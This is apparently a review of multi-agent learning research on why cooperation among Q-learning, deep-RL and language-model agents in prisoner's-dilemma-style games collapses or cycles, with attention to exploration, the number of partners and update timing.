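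Ding and colleagues explain the edge of the cooperative region by comparing two responses to a single defection. An agent that retaliates earns 0 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of gamma/(1 − gamma). An agent that tolerates a partner who defects every other round alternately earns 1 and −0.2, for a total of (1 − 0.2 × gamma)/(1 − gamma²). Retaliating earns more when gamma is above about 0.57. The published formula has a sign error and gives 0.48. Ding and colleagues also derive a limit on alpha, which is 0.51 when gamma is 0.9.

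They conclude that tolerance could be an early warning that cooperation is about to fail, which would be useful because the cooperation rate itself may not provide one. However, their evidence comes from comparing pairs with different learning parameters. It shows that pairs near the edge of the cooperative region are more tolerant, but not that tolerance rises shortly before a particular collapse.

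Exploration was switched off after 200 million rounds to measure its effect. Each pair of agents then settled into a single pattern, such as constant cooperation, constant defection or alternation between the two. With alpha at 0.1 and gamma at 0.9, the pairs had cooperated more while exploring than they did afterward when the temptation to defect was small, but less when it was large.

### Exploration in games whose state changes

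In some games the agents' actions change the environment as well as their payoffs. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* studies such games with actor-critic learners, which store action probabilities separately from their value estimates. The estimates adjust much faster than the probabilities, so they are accurate by the time behaviour changes. This removes the outdated estimates that drive the epsilon-greedy cycle.

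Exploration in this model is a steady pull towards random choice, with strength eta. If z is the logarithm of the ratio between two action probabilities, then, with a suitable unit of time:

rate of change of z = difference in the actions' values − eta × z

Without the last term, an agent's preference accumulates every past difference in value. With it, old differences fade, so a strong preference lasts only if the preferred action keeps earning more. The paper proves that when eta is 0, the learners cannot settle at any stable point where all actions remain in use. They may circle forever or drift towards using only some of the actions.

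In the paper's two-state version of Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Learners without exploration go round closed loops when gamma is 0 and move chaotically when gamma is 0.95. With eta at 0.1, the oscillations die out and both players choose each action half the time. This game isn't a social dilemma, because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

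The paper reports cooperative and defecting resting points, but no cycle, in its prisoner's dilemma with a degrading environment. With gamma at 0.9 and eta at 1.5, the defecting resting point disappears, and agents reach cooperation from every starting point where both actions are in use. Stronger exploration, with eta at 3 or 5.5, also weakens the preference for cooperating. The model replaces random exploration with its average effect, so it cannot show whether chance fluctuations would sustain an oscillation.

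### Deep-learning and language-model agents

Bertrand and colleagues also tested a neural network in place of the table of estimates. It played a random opponent for 500 iterations and then played against itself while its exploration declined. They plot its probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The network first learned to cooperate more widely, and around iteration 6,000 it learned to defect after rounds in which only one player had defected, which completed the win-stay, lose-shift strategy. The plot shows a single move from defection to cooperation with no later collapse, though the decline in exploration also made a collapse less likely.

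A different learning rule gives the opposite result in the same kind of game. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), agents also remember the last round, but they use policy gradient to adjust their action probabilities directly, in whichever direction raises their payoff. These agents failed to find lasting cooperation even under extremely favourable conditions. They cooperated reliably only when cooperation was the dominant strategy, in which case the game is no longer a social dilemma.

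Language models trained in this way also stop cooperating. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models on their own payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. In the prisoner's dilemma, they labelled the actions A and B to make the game harder for the models to recognise. Language models tend to start out cooperative, but in all three games average rewards converged to what greedy agents earn. The training curves show a decline without recovery. This is fairly strong evidence against cycles hidden by the averaging, because regular returns to cooperation would have kept the average above that level.

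Piche and colleagues obtained lasting cooperation with Advantage Alignment, a training method that accounts for how an agent's actions affect its opponent's learning. Agents trained this way are not independent learners in the sense used here.

Other experiments keep the models' weights fixed during play, so an agent can adapt only by responding to the history in its prompt. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Six players each started with 40 units and contributed 0, 2 or 4 units per round for ten rounds. If the group contributed less than 120 units in total, each player lost its remaining units with probability p.

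Four of the five models contributed about an equal share of the target at every positive value of p. Four also contributed when p was zero, although contributing could then only reduce their payoff. Several models correctly identified which strategy would earn more at different levels of risk, but their contributions hardly changed. Cooperation in these groups was mostly a fixed default, neither learned from payoffs nor part of a cycle.

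Cooperation did collapse in another ten-round experiment, reported in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), where three agents moved together towards defection in the final rounds. A fixed last round could explain this single decline.

*SODE* (2026) describes a test that could help distinguish an end-game effect from learning. Five agents play each other in repeated ten-round matches, and the researchers record when each agent first defects. If the agents first defect earlier with each set of matches, they are learning to anticipate the end. If they always first defect in the last round or two, they may be responding only to the fixed length of the game.

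*The Memory Curse* (2026) mostly avoids the problem by telling agents that another round will follow with a probability such as 99%. It tested seven models in four social dilemmas and let them see between 0 and 80 past rounds. Longer recall weakened their intention to cooperate. Because this result compares memory lengths, it doesn't rule out fluctuations in cooperation within a single game.

None of these studies of deep-learning and language-model agents reports cooperation that repeatedly collapses and recovers. The ten-round games could hardly have shown it, because even the fast cycles in Di and colleagues' population take more than 100 rounds.

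## How the number of partners and the timing of updates affect cycles

The cooperation rate of a population is an average over its members, so it swings only if many of them change their behaviour in the same direction at about the same time. Suppose each of 10,000 agents repeatedly cooperated for 70 rounds and then defected for 40, with the agents spread evenly over this cycle. About 64% would cooperate in every round, and the rate would hardly move.

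Such out-of-step cycles would not last either. One agent barely affects the other 9,999, so if the cooperation rate stays level, each agent faces an effectively fixed environment. Defection earns more there, so each agent eventually learns to keep defecting. Cooperation can return only if the payoff from defecting falls for many agents at once and they switch back together.

### A threshold in the number of partners

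In the main runs of the oscillating population, every agent plays all the others. Di and colleagues also ran a version in which each agent plays only n randomly drawn partners per round and learns from its average payoff. Cooperation stays near zero when n is below a threshold, and the population goes through large periodic swings when n is at or above it. They show the threshold on a plot but don't state its value.

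Their explanation is sampling error. An agent's partners are a sample of the population, and with a cooperation rate of x the share of cooperators among them typically differs from x by √(x(1 − x)/n). In percentage points, this gives:

| Cooperation rate | n = 4 | n = 100 | n = 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 22.4 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 15.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

The formula assumes independent draws, so the values in the last column are slightly too high. An agent with 9,999 different partners meets everyone else and has no sampling error.

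Agents with few partners do not all react alike. Suppose 10% of the population cooperates during a disorder phase, b is 1.2, and each defector's Q(D) is about 0.15. If everyone meets everyone, all defectors earn 0.12, lower their Q(D) slightly and move towards cooperation together. If each agent meets only four others, 66% of the defectors meet no cooperator and earn nothing, while the other 34% earn at least 0.3 and raise their Q(D). The agents then reach the switching point at different times rather than together.

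Di and colleagues support their explanation by plotting the payoffs of a few agents against the cooperation rate. Below the threshold, the two are uncorrelated. Above it, the correlation strengthens with n, until at n = 9,999 the points lie on a line. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the lack of cycles may itself cause the lack of correlation. With four partners, a cooperator's payoff would have a correlation of 0.67 with the cooperation rate if that rate varied around 40% with a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation would be 0.02 if cooperation stayed near 2%, varying only through random exploration.

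Sampling error also shrinks smoothly as n grows, so it cannot produce a sharp threshold by itself. The sharpness probably comes from feedback, since agents that switch together change everyone's payoff, which keeps them aligned. Having all agents in a round play the same four randomly chosen opponents would test this, because their payoffs would be just as noisy but the noise would be shared. Compte's pairs cooperated far more when their noise was shared, and if the population behaves similarly, it should cycle even with n = 4.

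The threshold should also depend on alpha. When alpha is 0.1, an agent's estimate for an action it always plays is about as precise as an average over 19 rounds, so four partners per round give it as much information as 76 partners in a single round. Di and colleagues do not report whether slower learners need fewer partners.

### Fixed neighbours on a lattice

Having more partners does not help every population of Q-learners. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) placed 2,500 agents on a square lattice and gave each between 1 and 12 fixed neighbours. The payoffs were 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.1 for a lone defector and −0.1 for a lone cooperator. Alpha was 0.1, gamma 0.9 and epsilon 0.01, and all agents updated together. Each run lasted two million rounds, and they measured the last 10,000.

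Cooperation was most common with three neighbours. Agents with one neighbour defected almost all the time and changed their action in about 2% of rounds. Agents with two neighbours cooperated for about 8 rounds in a row and defected for about 20. With three neighbours, these runs lasted about 6 and 15 rounds, which implies that an agent cooperated in somewhat under 30% of rounds. With twelve, agents cooperated for a single round at a time and changed their action in 14% of rounds.

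The volatility with many neighbours does not appear to be a cycle. Ku and colleagues describe it as chaotic and close to random. Their plots of cooperation over time average 50 runs, which could hide cycles. However, their theory treats neighbours as independent, and it matches the simulation better as the number of neighbours grows, which would be surprising if large groups of agents were switching together.

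Ku and colleagues conclude that agents need a moderate amount of information. But in their design, adding neighbours also gives an agent more estimates to learn. An agent's state is the number of its neighbours that cooperated in the last round, so an agent with one neighbour stores 4 estimates and an agent with twelve stores 26, many of which it rarely updates. A higher alpha raised cooperation in large neighbourhoods and lowered it in small ones, which fits the idea that agents with many neighbours have too little experience of each state. Di and colleagues' agents have no state, so extra partners make their payoffs more accurate without giving them more to learn.

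The result for one neighbour is also hard to attribute to a lack of information. Ding and colleagues' pairs cooperated with the same alpha, gamma and epsilon, even though their payoffs made defection more tempting. Those agents remembered their own last move as well as their partner's. On the lattice, each agent also picks its neighbours at random, and the choice apparently need not be mutual. An agent cannot reward or punish its only neighbour if that neighbour learns from somebody else.

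In networks where a few hubs have very many links, cooperation was highest with four neighbours and close to zero among the hubs. On the lattice, it was negligible for every neighbourhood size when gamma was 0.7 or less. Di and colleagues' population goes through cycles with gamma at 0, so its cooperation must have a different source.

### Agents that share one network

If similar signals help agents cooperate, agents that share a single set of estimates should do well. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network to choose actions for 900 agents on a lattice, each playing its four neighbours. The agents do not learn independently, because the network learns from everyone's payoffs. Each training step changes every agent's policy at once.

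Agents choose by the logit rule, with a temperature that falls during 95,000 steps of training. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. A lone defector gets 1 + d and a lone cooperator gets −d, with d between 0.10 and 0.40. Cooperation fell as either d or the amount of exploration rose. With d at 0.25, cooperation was fairly high when the average temperature in the first half of training was below about 0.2, and declined steadily at higher temperatures.

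Weng and Lee attribute the decline to the network's limited inputs, which are only the last moves of an agent and its neighbours. The network therefore cannot distinguish a neighbour's experiment early in training from a settled habit later on. When the researchers added the current temperature and the progress of training to the inputs, cooperation no longer fell with exploration. Without these additions, more exploration shrank the gap between the values of the two actions towards zero, while the values themselves stayed stable. A logit agent with a gap of exactly zero cooperates half the time, so some preference for defection must have remained wherever fewer than half the agents cooperated.

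They also divided the agents into ten random groups of 90, each with its own network, and report that this relieves the collapse. However, they measured how large d could become before cooperation fell below 55% for the single network, but had to use 15% for the groups because the groups cooperated much less to begin with. Separate networks made cooperation less sensitive to exploration, but not more common. The single network's higher starting level is consistent with Bertrand and colleagues' proof for players that share one table and therefore switch together.

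Weng and Lee switched learning off for the 5,000 steps in which they measured cooperation, so their results don't show whether the population would cycle if it kept learning.

### Random partners and unequal learning speeds

Having too few random partners destroys cooperation in Di and colleagues' population, but random partners can restore it among agents that remember the last round. Merrill and McAvoy (2025), in *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, simulated 50 such agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each repeated game, every agent adjusted its probabilities of cooperating in the direction that would have raised its own payoff. Agents that kept the same partner soon learned to defect and never recovered. Agents that received a new random partner each time also moved towards defection at first, but ended up cooperating.

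The same reversal occurred, though more slowly, when agents estimated the best direction from 250 rounds of play instead of calculating it exactly. In populations of 2 to 50, it occurred consistently with about 10 or more agents. It also depended on variety at the start, as agents controlled by neural networks recovered reliably when their initial strategies were fairly extreme but often failed to when they were more evenly mixed.

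Merrill and McAvoy suggest that agents with many partners meet forgiving strategies that let them return to cooperation. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) found a more exact mechanism in a model with no randomness after the start. Each of 2,500 agents has a probability p of cooperating after its partner cooperated and a probability q of cooperating after its partner defected. Each agent plays all the others, and all agents adjust both probabilities simultaneously. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b.

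If an agent cooperates more often, a partner's cooperation changes by p − q times the increase. Cooperating more with that partner therefore benefits the agent only if b × (p − q) exceeds c. In the main runs b is 1 and c is 0.5, so p − q must exceed 0.5. Only one agent in eight meets this condition when p and q start at random, and all agents quickly become unforgiving, with q close to zero.

The outcome then depends on how fast individual agents learn. When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in permanent defection. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, the slow learners still had a high p after q had fallen. Agents did better by cooperating with them, so the population recovered and settled on a strategy that always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Wolfe and Plotkin also prove that a population with equal rates cannot recover from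 a disturbance in this way.

In both models, cooperation declines once and is then restored for good, so neither shows a recurring cycle. They also show that learning at the same pace is not always an advantage. Agents that can retaliate benefit when some of them lag behind, because those agents keep rewarding cooperation while the others defect. The agents in Di and colleagues' model cannot reward specific agents, and they recover only by switching together.

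### Simultaneous and one-at-a-time learning

Agents that learn simultaneously can all switch together because they respond to the same round before any of them has changed. If they learn one at a time, the first switches alone, and the next responds to a slightly changed population.

One-at-a-time learning also makes the agents' estimates diverge. If a simulation picks one of 10,000 agents at random 10,000 times, it misses about 37% of them and picks 26% more than once. After 100 such sweeps, an agent has made 100 updates on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Cooperation faced a further obstacle in Zhang and colleagues' population, where it died out. Only the agent that was learning explored, so two agents never experimented with cooperation in the same round.

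A study of imitation isolates the effect of timing more clearly than any study of Q-learning. Wardil and da Silva (2010), in *Distinguishing the opponents in the prisoner dilemma in well-mixed populations*, let each player use a different move against each opponent. A player compares its total payoff with that of a random opponent. If the opponent did better, the player may copy the opponent's move and use it in its own worst-paying interaction. Moves are random at the start, so a quarter of all interactions are mutual cooperation. When players updated one at a time, cooperation fell to about this level and stayed there. When all updated together, it fell to the same level and then slowly rose to 100%.

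Under these rules, mutual defection can become mutual cooperation only if both players change their move against each other in the same round. This rarely happens, so recovery took an extremely long time in large populations. There is no cycle because the replacement rule never destroys mutual cooperation.

Some kinds of oscillation occur without simultaneous updating. Zhang and colleagues' agents produced regular surges in the snowdrift game even though they learned one at a time, and Galla's pairs kept oscillating when each agent updated at random times. Galla's agents evaluate tit for tat without having to play it, so one can stop defecting without waiting for the other.

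The effect of timing varies in other models. In *Prisoner's dilemma on dynamic networks under perfect rationality*, agents can also cut and form links. The swings in cooperation shrank to a range of about 12% of the population as each agent became less likely to update in a given step. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review, reports a dispute over whether cooperation on lattices depends on simultaneous updating, and cites work on snowdrift games in which one-at-a-time updating could either help or harm cooperation.

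### Comparing the two populations

Timing is therefore a plausible reason why the population in Di and colleagues' simulation goes through cycles in the prisoner's dilemma and the one in Zhang and colleagues' does not, but the two simulations also differ in many other ways. Both have 10,000 agents, each of which plays all the others. To make the payoffs comparable, the table rescales Zhang and colleagues' game so that mutual cooperation has a payoff of 1 and mutual defection has a payoff of 0.

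| | Di and colleagues: cycles | Zhang and colleagues: no cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Agents learning in each round | All | One, picked at random |
| Agents exploring in each round | All | Only the one learning |
| State | None | Own last action |
| Gamma | 0 | 0.9 |
| Alpha | Not stated | 0.9 |
| Epsilon | Typically 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Lone defector earns | b, above 1 | 1.375 |
| Lone cooperator earns | −c, probably about 0 | −0.125 |
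| Starting estimates | Equal to the value of constant mutual defection | Far below that value |

The last row is easy to overlook because all estimates start at zero in both simulations. In Di and colleagues' game, mutual defection gives a payoff of zero. In Zhang and colleagues' original units, constant mutual defection is worth 20, so any action an agent tries looks better than one it has not tried. Wunder and colleagues found that low starting estimates can rule out cycles between two learners.

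The loss to a lone cooperator may matter more, because it can keep a population trapped in defection. When that loss is 0.125, cooperating yields a lower payoff than mutual defection whenever fewer than one agent in nine cooperates.

No study has turned one population's behaviour into the other's by changing just one of these features. Zhang and colleagues come closest for payoffs, since the same learners oscillate in the snowdrift game. When they varied the learning parameters alpha, gamma and epsilon, average cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma stayed close to zero. Large cycles would have raised that average, so these parameters alone probably don't explain the absence of such cycles. But in all of those runs, agents learned one at a time and had a state. Di and colleagues left out the state because, they argue, an agent's own action does not describe its environment, but they did not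 test the effect of adding it. Wardil and da Silva isolated the effect of timing, but only for imitation.

To separate the causes, a simulation could start from Di and colleagues' population and vary update timing (all agents at once or one at a time), state (none or own last action), gamma (0 or 0.9) and the loss to a lone cooperator (0 or 0.125). Running all 16 combinations would also show whether two features matter only together. Alpha, epsilon, b and the starting estimates would stay the same, and all agents would explore in every version so that changing the timing did not also change which agents explore.

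*Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) describes a scheme in which a randomly chosen fraction f of the agents updates in each step, from a single agent up to all of them. With f at 0.01, an agent learns about once in 100 steps, so runs with different values of f would have to be compared after equal numbers of updates per agent. Each run would also need its own plot of the cooperation rate. If the swings shrink steadily as f falls, simultaneous learning sustains them. If they continue when agents learn one at a time but vanish when cooperating alone lowers an agent's payoff, the payoffs explain why only one of the two populations cycles.
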